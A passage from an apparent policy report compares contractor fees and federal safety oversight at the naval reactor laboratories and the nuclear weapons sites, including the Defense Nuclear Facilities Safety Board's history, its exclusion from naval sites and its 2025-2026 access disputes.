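### Fluor's fixed fee and Triad's award fee

Both contractors receive a fee on top of their reimbursed costs. The Department of Energy's *Solicitation, Offer and Award*, the contract Fluor won in 2018, sets out the naval terms. Each year Naval Reactors calculates the fee from a formula and then halves it, apparently because Fluor offered a 50 percent discount in its bid. The fee stays the same if the work costs more or less than expected.

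Fluor's fee was $5.3 million for fiscal 2019 and $5.2 million for fiscal 2020, according to the Department of Energy's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract*. Each fee was about 0.3 percent of the contract's estimated cost of $1.7 billion a year. Notices collected by HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, show that Fluor also earns a fixed fee on a separate Navy contract for the same laboratories. If the Navy paid the same rate, Fluor's two fees would total a little over $9 million a year.

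Officials can still reduce a fixed fee after serious failures in safety or security. The naval contract includes a section on applying the department's conditional-payment clause, which allows these reductions.

NNSA sets the criteria for Triad's award fee in advance, in documents such as its *FY 2025 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* (2024). After the year ends, program and support offices at headquarters and officials in the field give their views, drawing partly on Triad's self-assessments. Headquarters then tells the field office the result. In *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination*, for example, Robbins (2024) told the Los Alamos field office manager that Triad had earned a rating of 91 percent.

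The next year Triad earned 89 percent, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025). NNSA judged it on six goals. Four of them (weapons, global nuclear security, science and supporting operations) were worth up to $19.9 million, of which Triad earned about $18 million.

| | Naval laboratories | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Fluor Marine Propulsion | Triad National Security |
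| Length | Five years from October 2018, plus one five-year option | Five years from November 2018, plus five option periods |
| Current end date | September 2028 | October 2028 |
| Estimated value over ten years | $17 billion from the Energy Department and about $13 billion from the Navy | $25 billion |
| Fee | Fixed: $5.3 million in fiscal 2019, from the Energy Department alone | Award: $19.9 million at stake on four of six goals in fiscal 2025 |
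| How officials set the fee | Formula and annual negotiation | Annual rating by NNSA |

The fees come from different years and leave out parts of both companies' income, so the table cannot give an exact ratio, but it suggests that Naval Reactors gets its results without paying more than NNSA does.

### High ratings despite known problems

Half of the $19.9 million depended on weapons work, and Triad earned 90 percent of that half. NNSA praised it for helping to produce the first B61-13 bomb a year early and for restoring a plutonium-recycling process that Los Alamos had lost in 2013. But Triad carried out only five of ten planned experiments at one test facility. It also had growing difficulties in the plutonium building, PF-4, including equipment malfunctions and breaches of operating discipline. NNSA still concluded that Triad had no significant performance problems under the weapons goal.

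Nuclear safety and waste came under supporting operations, which had $4.3 million at stake. Triad earned 85 percent of it. A rating of 95 percent would have earned about $430,000 more, a small sum for a laboratory operator whose contract averages $2.5 billion a year. Triad probably cares more about its reputation and its chance of keeping the contract.

Most other contractors at the active weapons sites also did well. ExchangeMonitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* listed awards of 91 or 92 percent at Y-12, Pantex, Kansas City, Livermore, Sandia and Nevada. Livermore's award was about $46.6 million out of a possible $51.1 million, according to *What NNSA’s FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*, a critical account by the local advocacy group Tri-Valley CAREs.

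If nearly every contractor earns about 90 percent of the available fee, an award fee works much like a fixed fee with an annual inspection. Contractors can lose more when fees depend on specific milestones. Savannah River's contractor earned only about $13 million of a possible $32 million in such fees in fiscal 2025. NNSA can also penalize a conspicuous failure, but only after it happens. It withheld most of the Los Alamos contractor's fee after the waste drum burst in 2014.

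### How often the contracts change hands

Fluor won the naval work in open competition, according to Seapower's *Naval Reactors Awards Naval Nuclear Laboratory Contracts to Fluor Marine Propulsion*. Bechtel had held the previous contract for about ten years, judging by the amendments in NNSA's *Naval Nuclear Laboratory*, which begin in December 2008. Fluor has since received its five-year extension, as Defense and Munitions' *Naval Nuclear Laboratory* reported.

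Triad's position is almost the same. NNSA exercised all five of Triad's option periods together after considering its performance and price, according to GovConWire's *NNSA Extends Triad National Security's Los Alamos Lab O&M Contract Period*. Contract length can therefore explain little of any current difference between the two systems.

Long tenure did not protect Los Alamos either. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Management Program Moves Ahead Without Protests* recounted that the University of California ran the laboratory alone for most of its history. The university was still the sole manager during the plutonium-238 releases of 1994 and 2003 and the shutdown of 2004. Los Alamos also had serious problems under a later consortium that included private companies: the plutonium stoppage of 2013 and the drum accident of 2014.

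### The Safety Board's case against "what, not how"

In 2003 Energy Department officials told the Safety Board that they wanted to specify "what" contractors should achieve but not "how," and to pay them based on measured results. The officials expected this to encourage innovation and save money. Linton Brooks of NNSA said the agency's reforms were curing "pervasive micro-management."

Matthews and colleagues argued that the department was giving up too much control because, as the owner of the sites, it would have to live with the consequences of methods it had not chosen. The department also planned to rebid contracts more often, and contractors generally planned only five years ahead as a result. Weapons facilities last for decades, and some waste stays dangerous for far longer. A contractor could therefore look efficient by postponing a problem until someone else held the contract.

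They also doubted that anyone could write a useful performance target for a rare catastrophe. If the target is "no criticality accidents", officials learn that a contractor has missed it only when an accident happens. Contractors earned rewards for meeting milestones, but their safety practices drew attention mainly when they failed. Because most shortcuts do not cause accidents, a manager who meets a deadline by taking a shortcut may conclude that it was safe.

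At Savannah River, for example, the department tried in 2001 to reuse waste tanks from the 1950s to avoid slowing a plant that turned waste into glass. The first tank leaked immediately. The department and its contractor managed the waste in the leaking tank, without lowering it below all the known leaks, to limit the effect on glass production.

Matthews and colleagues were also uneasy about how the department chose its rules. In the mid-1990s it had moved many detailed instructions from binding orders into guides and standards, which contractors could treat as optional. Under the newer plan, contracting officers would start with a minimal set of safety requirements and negotiate additions with the contractor. The board's specialists saw no reason to expect officials who had failed to remove unnecessary rules to be better at adding the ones that were needed.

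They acknowledged that the changes had raised productivity, and they did not show that sites with stronger financial incentives had more accidents. Their argument about the direction of the incentives is persuasive, but they did not establish how much those incentives increased the danger.

### The Augustine-Mies panel's case against compliance checks

Ten years later the Augustine-Mies panel made nearly the opposite complaint. Congress had created the panel under a 2013 law to review how the government ran the nuclear weapons enterprise. Its chairmen, former Lockheed Martin head Norman Augustine and retired admiral Richard Mies, presented early findings at a March 2014 hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Report of the Advisory Panel* (2015).

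Mies told the committee that a trusted partnership between the government and its laboratories had deteriorated over two decades into an adversarial relationship between customer and contractor. He blamed unclear responsibility for risk, and fees and contracts that encouraged officials to check compliance one transaction at a time. He said that too many people could stop essential work, and that those responsible for getting it done often had their decisions ignored or overturned.

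Award fees probably encourage this kind of checking. An official who wants to give a contractor 85 percent instead of 95 percent needs evidence to defend the decision, and the contractor has a financial reason to dispute it. Both sides then spend time on records that may do little to improve the work.

*Prepared Statement by Co-Chairman, Admiral Richard Mies* later summarized the panel's remedies for Congress. The panel wanted fixed fees instead of award fees, with contract extensions as the main reward for good work. It also wanted fewer audits, inspections and formal requests for data, and changes to field office staffing.

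The proposed payment system closely resembles Fluor's naval contract, which combines a fixed fee with a five-year option. At the 2014 hearing, Augustine also praised Naval Reactors' "world-class performance." But Naval Reactors pairs simple payment terms with constant inspection of Fluor's work, so fixed fees at Los Alamos would copy only part of the naval arrangement.

### Critics of the panel

The panel's advice suited the contractors, and several of its members had ties to them. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, pointed out that Augustine's former company ran Sandia and helped run Y-12 and Pantex. Mies was on the boards of Los Alamos, Livermore and a company that helped manage Livermore. Two other panelists sat on laboratory boards.

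Another member, the former congresswoman Heather Wilson, had received nearly $450,000 from contractors at four nuclear sites after leaving office. The department's inspector general reported that some officials believed Sandia had hired her with federal money to lobby for an extension of Lockheed's contract. Wilson denied working as a lobbyist. The department ordered Sandia to return the money it had paid her.

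The inspector general's office had long urged stricter supervision of contractors, while the panel recommended less regulation and fewer federal overseers in the field. The panel also repeated contractors' complaints that they had to hire two people to answer each federal overseer's questions. That figure may be exaggerated, since contractors had an interest in making oversight look expensive.

The members' ties do not show that their advice on fees was wrong. NNSA, which had no fee of its own to protect, reached a similar conclusion about fees in an internal review in 2022. ExchangeMonitor reported that the reviewers thought paying contractors each year for meeting milestones could put profits in conflict with national security. They proposed five-year contracts with five-year extensions for good performance.

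Whether fixed fees would favor contractors depends mostly on the size of the fees. Fluor's Energy Department fee is about 0.3 percent of estimated costs. At Pantex, the Department of Energy (2024) applied a rate of 4.75 percent to a narrower set of costs and set a fixed fee of $3.4 million for October 2024 alone. That fee included a payment for separating the plant from the contractor's other operations. The Pantex contractor earned almost two-thirds as much in that month as the department paid Fluor for a year at the naval laboratories.

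### Whether both complaints can be right

The two complaints are compatible if the amount of control matters less than who exercises it. Naval Reactors controls the work in great detail, but it is one office whose engineers can judge a request and approve it. Control at a weapons site can be just as detailed, but it is divided among several offices, where some of the people asking questions cannot judge the answers and others cannot approve the work.

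Both sides offer support for this reading. Matthews and colleagues complained that responsibility for safety was scattered and that official roles kept changing, and Mies complained of poorly defined chains of command. The board's specialists also did not think that more inspection was always better. They described the department's inspections during its late-1980s crackdown as frequent but disorganized, and wrote that contractors had struggled to keep up with changing requirements. Safety risks fell partly because the sites were doing less work.

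A simpler explanation is that the board and the panel saw the department at different times. The department was loosening its control when the board held its hearings, and it may have tightened it again before the panel began work. Matthews and colleagues themselves wrote that emphasis had swung between production and safety for decades. Each group could have been right about its own period, however competent the overseers were.

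The two groups disagreed about safety oversight as well as the amount of paperwork. The board's specialists wanted overlapping safety checks and a department whose role as safety regulator was separate from its role as owner and customer. The panel wanted to eliminate overlapping staffs and let the director of the weapons program decide which risks to accept. Naval Reactors' practices partly support both positions. The program audits its contractors repeatedly, as the board would have liked, but its director both runs the program and regulates its safety, which is closer to the panel's model.

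Researchers could test the idea that unity and competence matter more than the amount of control by sampling federal demands made to Bettis and Los Alamos. For each demand, they could record who made it, whether that person had relevant technical training, whether another office had already asked for the same thing, and whether the answer changed the work. If Bettis received as many duplicate or uninformed demands per employee as Los Alamos, the explanation would fail.

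This explanation would also be seriously weakened if a weapons site cut federal checks on its work without gaining technical expertise, and then improved in both safety and delivery. Mies said relations between the government and the contractor had improved at Kansas City. But that plant makes non-nuclear parts, so its experience is weak evidence about plutonium work.

The naval spent fuel facility is a partial counterexample, because a single office closely controlled the work there and faults were still not corrected promptly. Unified technical control may work well for reactors and radiation, which Naval Reactors knows best, but do little for ordinary construction.

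### Contracts and self-assessment in 2025 and 2026

NNSA has not adopted the panel's main proposal on fees. The 2022 internal review also recommended dropping award fees, according to a trade-press article reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group (2022), but Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, had not yet decided whether to do so. NNSA was still paying award fees at Los Alamos and most other active weapons sites in fiscal 2025.

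NNSA extended the Livermore contract without competition so that it could put one of its large contracts out for bids every other year, according to its *LLNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026). The aim was to attract more bidders. NNSA has also invited bids for Savannah River, where the winner is due to take over in 2027. The naval laboratories kept their fixed fee, which also applied to a $1.03 billion contract addition reported in ExchangeMonitor's *Fluor Marine Propulsion receives $1.03 billion mod for Naval Nuclear Lab work* (2026).

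The clearest recent evidence about oversight comes from the cleanup sites and mostly supports the Safety Board's old concern. In August 2026 GAO reported on how Environmental Management used contractors' self-assessment systems at Hanford, Idaho and Los Alamos. The Hanford and Idaho field offices had declared their contractors' systems effective, but neither had defined "effective" or set criteria for it.

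Problems at Hanford and Idaho gave good reason to doubt those declarations. The Hanford contractor reviewed 33 of its more serious issues and found that it had improperly closed and poorly documented 13. Idaho had 15 radiological events in eight months that put people at risk of excessive exposure. Most happened during routine work, and in some, people failed to wear dosimeters or ignored radiation boundaries. Naval Reactors had issued an incident report for a similar lapse by one worker, but Environmental Management's headquarters did not know about the pattern at Idaho until GAO asked.

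Headquarters tracked 64 issues across all the cleanup sites in fiscal years 2024 and 2025, while one Hanford contractor identified more than 4,600. Headquarters does not need to track every small fault, but its officials could not explain how they had chosen the 64. They had not done their planned assessments of field offices since 2020.

GAO found no evidence that any of the three sites had reduced a contractor's fee for poor self-assessment in fiscal 2022 through 2024. At Los Alamos, officials listed progress in self-assessment among the strengths of the cleanup contractor, N3B, in fiscal 2023. A review that N3B commissioned that year found that its employees were reluctant to record problems and managers pressed them to rate problems as minor. N3B earned 95 percent of its available fee for fiscal 2025, or more than $15.8 million, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Environmental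 Management Los Alamos Field Office Awards N3B 95 Percent*. Its self-assessment may have improved by then.

Divided oversight was also part of the problem. The Idaho contractor sorted issues into five levels of seriousness, while the field office used three. Hanford's field office introduced common terms for its contractors in 2022, and officials said this let them compare contractors and spot trends. This is modest evidence for having one overseer set the terms, although Hanford's contractor still closed serious issues improperly.

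Environmental Management expects to rely more on contractors' self-assessments as its own staff shrinks. The Energy Department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including one to write clear expectations for self-assessment into contracts, with consequences for failing to meet them. This could discourage contractors from reporting problems if officials penalize them for the number they find. Field staff told GAO that one contractor had already rated an issue as less serious than the staff did. A fee would need to reward contractors for finding faults early and correcting them. Officials can judge whether contractors have done so only if they know the work well enough to check.

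## The safety board that has no authority over naval reactors

Environmental Management's headquarters learned of the pattern of radiological events at Idaho only because GAO, an outside auditor, asked about it. The weapons sites also have a permanent outside reviewer, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which Congress created in 1988. The naval sites have a better nuclear safety record than the weapons sites, even though the Safety Board has no authority over them.

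### Why Congress created the board

In the 1980s the Energy Department set and enforced its own nuclear safety rules at the weapons sites, and Congress came to doubt that this could work. According to a Library of Congress history of the board, GAO wrote 21 reports on the weapons complex between 1979 and 1987 and repeatedly called for more independent oversight. GAO argued that overseers inside the department would inevitably trade off safety against production when they set budgets.

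Senator John Glenn of Ohio began investigating Fernald, a uranium plant in his state, in 1985. His hearings revealed that more than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked from the plant into a river valley over three decades. The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 made Congress much more willing to legislate, and the department then asked a National Academy of Sciences panel to study its largest reactors. In October 1987 the panel reported that officials had relied "almost entirely" on contractors to identify safety concerns, partly because the contractors had more technical skill and experience.

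Members of Congress disagreed about how much power an outside body should have. One House bill would have put the weapons complex under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors. The commission did not want the job, citing its limited resources, the technical differences between commercial reactors and weapons plants, and the value of keeping civilian and military nuclear work apart. Another bill, from Representative Norman Dicks of Washington, would have created an administrator who could suspend operations at a dangerous facility. Glenn proposed a board of experts.

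Congress chose to create a board without the power to suspend anything, although sponsors of the bills had said they did not want another "toothless tiger."

### What the board can and cannot do

Under the law reprinted in DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2020), the president appoints five nuclear safety experts with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to the same party, and none may have a significant financial relationship with the department or its contractors. The board can employ up to 130 people. It can station inspectors at the sites, subpoena witnesses and documents, and require the secretary of energy to submit reports.

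The board's main tool is the formal recommendation. The board sends a draft to the secretary, who has 30 days to comment. Once the board publishes the final version, the secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject it. If the secretary rejects it, the board must reaffirm or revise it, and the secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and report to Congress. If the secretary accepts it, the department must write a plan and normally carry it out within a year. If the board believes the threat is imminent or severe, the president decides instead.

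The energy secretary can refuse a recommendation from the board but has to explain the refusal publicly, unless the matter is classified. The board cannot license a facility, fine a contractor or order a shutdown. It reviews the designs of new facilities but may not delay their construction.

Congress once gave the board something close to a veto. A 1991 law barred the department from resuming plutonium operations at Rocky Flats until the board determined that the department's response to three of the board's recommendations adequately protected public health and safety.

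### The naval exclusion

The board has authority over "defense nuclear facilities." The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* defines that term to exclude "any facility or activity covered by Executive Order No. 12344," the 1982 order that sets out the powers of the director of Naval Reactors.

The clause gives no reason for the exclusion, and at least one draft of the bill contained the clause in the same words. The testimony recounted in the Library of Congress history was about weapons reactors, waste tanks and Rocky Flats, so Congress was probably not thinking much about naval sites. Congress had also protected the executive order by law in 1984, and an outside board with a role in naval safety would have complicated the director's responsibility under that order. This is an inference from the timing, not an explanation that Congress gave.

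Congress later had several opportunities to reconsider the naval exclusion. The 1988 law told the board to study whether the department's nondefense nuclear facilities needed outside oversight, but it did not ask for a similar study of the naval sites. In 1991 Congress brought the assembly and testing of nuclear explosives under the board by removing the exclusion for that work, but it kept the naval exclusion. In 2002 the Senate proposed fines of up to $100,000 for violations of worker safety rules at department sites, and this provision also excluded naval propulsion, according to a summary on Wifcon, a website about federal contracting.

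### Why the naval sites did better without the board

Comparing the weapons sites with the naval reactor sites today can make outside oversight look less effective than it is, because Congress created the board in response to failures at the weapons sites. Many of the worst failures there happened before 1988, when neither group of sites had an outside nuclear safety reviewer.

The dates do show that a program could achieve a good nuclear safety record without a body like the board. The board's oversight also did not guarantee a good record. While the board was reviewing its work, Los Alamos had plutonium-238 releases in 2000 and 2003 and packed the drum that burst in 2014.

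Congress may instead have excluded Naval Reactors because it already had a good reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to copy what the Library of Congress history calls "the most successful model in the history of nuclear technology, Rickover's Nuclear Navy." The commission and the industry adopted more detailed rules, even for seemingly minor matters, and kept more disciplined records.

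When Congress excluded the naval sites from the board's authority in 1988, outsiders had checked the program's record less thoroughly than its reputation might suggest. The best evidence for the exclusion, a favorable GAO review, came three years later. The program's reputation is still the most plausible explanation for the exclusion, but it does not explain how the sites became safe.

Other outside checks could have done the board's work at the naval sites. The table compares them with the checks on the weapons sites.

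| Outside body | Naval sites | Weapons sites |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Board | No authority | Reviews and advises, but cannot order changes |
| Federal and state environmental agencies | Enforce pollution and hazardous waste laws | The same |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Reviews new reactor designs but does not license them | Little role |
| GAO, Congress and the department's inspector general | Audit, hold hearings and investigate complaints | The same |

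Environmental agencies have the most power of these bodies. In 1984 a federal judge ruled that the department had to obey hazardous waste law at Y-12, which had discharged 2.4 million pounds of mercury. In 1986 Congress made clear that government-owned sites could be put on the national list of the most contaminated places. State regulators have also used their powers at the naval sites, as Pennsylvania did at Bettis in 1990. But these agencies deal mainly with pollution and waste, and do not decide whether a reactor is safe to run.

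Congress also questions the director of Naval Reactors. In February 1987, Admiral McKee, then the director, gave a House subcommittee the program's environmental monitoring results and radiation exposure data (McKee 1987). Such hearings let members ask about the data, but the program itself supplied it.

These checks cannot explain much of the difference in safety, because the weapons sites had nearly all of them too, and GAO audited those sites far more often than the naval ones. Only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reviews were particular to the naval program, and they were voluntary and occasional. Naval Reactors' own engineers and field offices did most of the daily checking at the naval sites.

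### The 2016 inspector general letter

In August 2015 a former employee of the naval program alleged to the department's inspector general that the program lacked an adequate "safety basis" for some of its facilities, had not updated existing safety basis documents, and had not followed department regulations when it made major modifications. A safety basis is the analysis and controls meant to show that people can operate a nuclear facility safely.

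The Energy Department's Office of Inspector General audited Bettis and Knolls between January and November 2016. It found nothing to indicate that the program lacked adequate safety policies, procedures or practices. It did not substantiate two allegations, but partly substantiated another about updating documents, because the program had acknowledged that it needed to consider improvements.

Naval staff had found most of the gaps themselves. In 2011 they compared their practices with the department's main nuclear safety regulation, which does not apply to them. They concluded that their practices were at least as safe but listed several "major differences." By 2016 the program had dealt with two of these. It had sorted its facilities by how severe an accident could be and begun requiring a preliminary safety analysis for new ones.

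Other differences remained. The program had not fully considered whether each site should keep its safety documents together, or whether to combine its procedures for questions the existing safety analysis did not settle. Scattered documents can make it harder for an employee to find the limit that applies to a job.

The program's safety assessments also had a gap, because they covered possible radiation exposure only at the site boundary. The department's standard called for a fuller study of what an accident would do to people on the site. The program was considering adopting that standard, but it had put off this work and the rest of its action plan because of "higher Program priorities" and expected to resume in 2017.

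The same inspector general had been more critical of Los Alamos, which was subject to both the regulation and Safety Board oversight. In 2010 auditors found that the laboratory had not updated or fully implemented safety analyses for five of its 14 nuclear facilities. Five years later they found improvement, but also some significant, long-standing deficiencies. The comparison favors Naval Reactors and suggests that a binding rule and an outside reviewer do not ensure good safety documents.

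The letter is less reassuring about how quickly the naval program corrects itself. Some gaps had been open for five years, even though incident reports at the prototypes stay open until someone fixes the fault. The employee had raised concerns inside the program in May 2015 and resigned that July. Program officials said the employee had agreed that their planned actions were sufficient, but the employee still went to the inspector general. The auditors cautioned that their limited review might have missed some problems. If the board had had authority over the naval sites and had known about the gaps, it could have demanded a plan in 2011 with dates for fixing them.

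### The case against the exclusion

Naval Reactors still regulates itself, the kind of arrangement that Congress rejected for the weapons sites. In hearings in the late 1980s, critics compared the Energy Department's self-regulation to "Dracula guarding the blood bank." In principle, the same objection applies to the director of Naval Reactors, however well past directors have behaved.

The public also has to rely on the program's own safety reports, because no outside body has published a review as thorough as GAO's since 1991. Because the program is so secretive, even an accurate clean report is unlikely to persuade neighbors who already suspect the program of hiding something.

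The board's work at the weapons sites shows that secret programs can be reviewed independently. The law lets the board require classified information from the secretary, and for years it also published unclassified reports by its resident inspectors. The board would also have people who understood the naval program. In testimony in 2000, it named naval propulsion as one of three fields in which its technical staff had gained their practical experience.

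The naval program deliberately concentrates responsibility in one director, and a defender of the exclusion could argue that a second reviewer would blur it. That is a good argument against a regulator that could stop naval work, but a weaker one against the Safety Board, because the director could still reject its advice. Board review would, however, give more people access to secrets about submarine reactors and take up naval engineers' time with questions. Given the program's record, the gain in safety might be small, though public confidence would probably improve more.

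### Whether the board made the weapons sites safer

The board has changed what the department does, though nobody can count the accidents it has prevented. In 2009 it warned that a fire after an earthquake at PF-4, the plutonium building at Los Alamos, could expose people off site to more than 100 times the department's guideline dose. The department accepted the board's recommendation, and the laboratory removed flammable material and began strengthening the building. The board's Recommendation 2004-1 also led the department to create its central technical authorities.

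The board can keep pressing the department after it rejects a recommendation. The department rejected the board's 2019 recommendation on the tritium facilities at Savannah River, where a fire after an earthquake could endanger nearby workers. In 2023 the board responded by requiring the department to report annually on its progress in upgrading safety systems there.

The board has also investigated complaints from employees at Pantex, who alleged problems with the quality checks on parts that keep nuclear explosives safe during assembly and repair. In October 2025 it sent the department a list of 19 opportunities for improvement.

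Broader claims about the board's value mostly come from organizations with a stake in the question. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a coalition of advocacy groups, said the board's recommendations had saved millions of dollars by preventing accidents, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. In a 1998 report to Congress, the board argued that it had improved safety without the confrontation that regulation often brings, and advised against adding an outside regulator. It may have been right, but it had an interest in the outcome because a regulator could have replaced it.

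Recent fires at Los Alamos show that the board can draw attention to missing safety equipment but can't make the Energy Department install it. In June 2026 a glovebox caught fire in PF-4, the fourth preventable glovebox fire since 2023 by the board's count. Horwath (2026), in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*, reported that most gloveboxes there lacked the automatic fire suppression that the rules require.

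### The board in 2025 and 2026

The board is now weaker than at any time in its history. It needs three members for a quorum and lost it in January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. This was the second loss of a quorum ever, and both came within two years (GAO, 2025). The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left that October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. Her term runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

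The law gives the president 180 days after a term expires to nominate a replacement or explain the delay to a Senate committee. In November 2025 the board's inspector general reported that the Senate had received no formal nominations (DNFSB OIG, 2025). The Spokesman-Review reported that without new members the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations by January 2026. Lee was still signing the board's letters alone in July 2026.

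The board kept its access to information for several months after it lost its quorum. DNFSB (2025) told Congress in July 2025 that the department had not denied it any information in the previous six months. The board later wrote that, starting in October, NNSA sites left a growing number of its staff's requests unfulfilled. In January 2026 DNFSB (2026) reported delays but still no formal denials. On March 10, senior officials at NNSA and Environmental Management sent field offices new instructions not to give the board draft safety standards or internal deliberations, and to refer any request that might exceed the board's authority to headquarters and the lawyers.

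The officials argued that the board only advises and that the secretary must keep control of decisions. They also wrote that some field offices had complained of requests that went beyond the law, and that the board has no authority over nonnuclear buildings or the safety of the weapons themselves.

In a letter of April 29, DNFSB (2026) replied that the law entitles it to whatever access it "considers necessary." The secretary can withhold information only from a person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the information for his or her duties. After the department made similar claims in a 2018 order, Congress amended the law to limit the secretary's power to refuse access and to mention deliberative information explicitly. The board's argument is stronger on draft standards. The department is right that some buildings are outside the board's authority, but that does not justify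 withholding information about the buildings the board does oversee.

By July the board had counted eight explicit denials in six months. That month it reported to Congress that its difficulties with access were the most significant in its history (DNFSB 2026). It had been unable to review the electrical testers that help protect nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray current. NNSA had also approved permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety requirements for two Pantex facilities and refused to show the board the technical reviews behind the exemptions.

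The board also stopped posting its inspectors' regular reports for the public while it worked with the department on how to review them for sensitive content, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The dispute was still in the news in late November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site* (Neugeboren, 2026) described the board's complaints about redacted reports and missing schedules of hazardous work.

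Critics connect these restrictions to the department's effort to produce more weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026), which featured Connery, said a department initiative called Project Velocity appeared intended to weaken safety rules and oversight. The department says it maintains rigorous safety standards, but it is moving the weapons sites closer to the self-regulation that Naval Reactors practices. It is doing the same at the cleanup sites, with a much smaller federal staff than before.

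## Attempts to spread naval methods through the Energy Department

Self-regulation is only one part of the naval system. Since 1989 reformers have tried to bring other parts to the weapons sites or urged the Energy Department to learn from Naval Reactors. They copied different features each time, and the results help show which ones work on their own.

### Watkins and the tiger teams

Admiral James Watkins, who became energy secretary in 1989, was a nuclear submariner and a former chief of naval operations, the Navy's most senior officer. The Los Angeles Times' *Defense to Remain Focus at Energy Dept* described a military man with nuclear experience as a natural choice, because the department had become mostly military under President Reagan.

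Watkins told the Senate that his first priority was to change how the government ran the weapons complex. He wanted to replace a "deeply embedded 35-year culture" that had not absorbed the lessons of the Three Mile Island accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Nominee Tells Nuclear Goals*. *Watkins Pledges Nuclear Safety in Energy Dept* (1989), in the same newspaper, reports that he blamed officials' preoccupation with secrecy and production goals.

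On June 27, 1989, three weeks after the FBI raid on Rocky Flats, Watkins announced a ten-point plan. Its third point created independent audit teams, known as tiger teams, according to the Department of Energy (1992). They thoroughly reviewed each major site's environmental, safety and health programs. Watkins also reorganized the cleanup program so that regional offices reported to a single director at headquarters, according to GAO (1991). That December he kept plutonium work at Rocky Flats shut down until the plant resolved all safety concerns, and he changed the plant's management, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Watkins Sets Up Strict Rules at Weapons Plant* (1989).

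Watkins's central control and willingness to stop production matched naval practice, but his plan for contractor incentives did not. The Los Angeles Times' *‘New Course’ in Nuclear Safety Disclosed* reported that he wanted contracts to emphasize rewards for compliance. Naval Reactors offered its laboratories no such incentives, at least by 2003, when its deputy director, Thomas Beckett, testified to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

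The tiger teams finished all 35 assessments by November 1992. GAO credited them with establishing how far the major sites complied with the rules and with raising awareness throughout the department of the need to improve. Correcting the faults took much longer. GAO reported that by March 1992 the 23 facilities with approved correction plans had finished work on only 40 percent of the findings. It estimated that completing all the work could take as long as seven years, but Watkins left office in January 1993 after less than four years.

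The department began follow-up progress assessments in July 1991, but had completed them at only six of the 35 facilities when GAO reported in 1993. The first five reports described improvements, but also continuing weaknesses in how sites corrected faults. By comparison, Naval Reactors headquarters audited its two laboratories about ten times a year.

The department's headquarters safety office had also begun stationing permanent inspectors at some sites in March 1988, before Watkins arrived, GAO reported in 1993. But the department lacked enough qualified people to supervise the contractors well. GAO's 1990 report *DOE's Management and Oversight of the Nuclear Weapons Complex* listed the shortage of technically qualified staff among the department's long-standing problems. The department's own assessment of the Idaho laboratory found that the two field offices responsible for it had too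 few qualified federal technical staff for strong oversight.

Watkins copied the naval inspections without the workforce that made them useful. He may not have had much choice, since the department relied on 149,000 contract employees, according to GAO, and could not have trained enough engineers in four years to oversee them. His reforms probably made the sites safer, but so did the end of most weapons production, and nobody has separated the two effects.

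In the mid-1990s, at the Safety Board's urging, the department replaced the crackdown with Integrated Safety Management, which requires contractors to identify the hazards of a job and put controls in place before starting work. Matthews and colleagues wrote that contractors had partly succeeded in adopting it by 2004, but that the department itself used it unevenly.

### How far Naval Reactors was a model for NNSA

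Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) after a series of security problems at the weapons laboratories in the 1990s. The agency was semi-autonomous, with its own administrator and staff, but remained inside the Energy Department.

Representative Mac Thornberry of Texas, who helped create NNSA, said at a March 2014 House Armed Services Committee hearing that Congress had started from a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. He said Congress had taken "the more conservative option" instead of creating a fully independent agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A House panel he chaired wrote in 2000 that NNSA was meant to correct "confused lines of authority and responsibility" in the weapons complex.

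Naval Reactors was an obvious precedent for NNSA, since it had worked inside the department under its own director for decades. But neither Thornberry's account nor the passages quoted from his panel's report mention it as the model, so its influence on NNSA's design is uncertain. NNSA also resembles Naval Reactors only in part. The law that created NNSA preserved the naval director's eight-year term, as Beckett noted in his 2003 testimony, but did not extend it to the head of NNSA. In 2014, Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported that the Augustine-Mies panel was still likely to propose a fixed term for the administrator, like the one at Naval Reactors.

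NNSA's administrator also lacked the naval director's freedom to make decisions. The administrator received separate staff for matters such as safety and security, but the department kept its own offices for the same subjects and required major NNSA decisions to go through them. The Augustine-Mies panel recorded a field representative's complaint, which the National Academies quoted, that there were "no clear lines of appeal or decision making." Some of the department's support offices treated their own specialty as a mission in itself.

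Making NNSA semi-autonomous within the Energy Department gave the weapons program a separate organization, but not the authority that Naval Reactors had within its own. Officials had to satisfy both NNSA and department headquarters. Naval Reactors avoided most of these problems after it joined NNSA because the 1982 executive order still defined its director's powers.

### The Safety Board's hearings

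In 2003 and 2004 the Safety Board held eight public hearings on the department's plan to rely more on field offices and contractors for safety. The board wanted to know whether the plan would make a rare but severe nuclear accident more likely. It heard from the department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the board that had investigated the loss of *Columbia*, and Naval Reactors.

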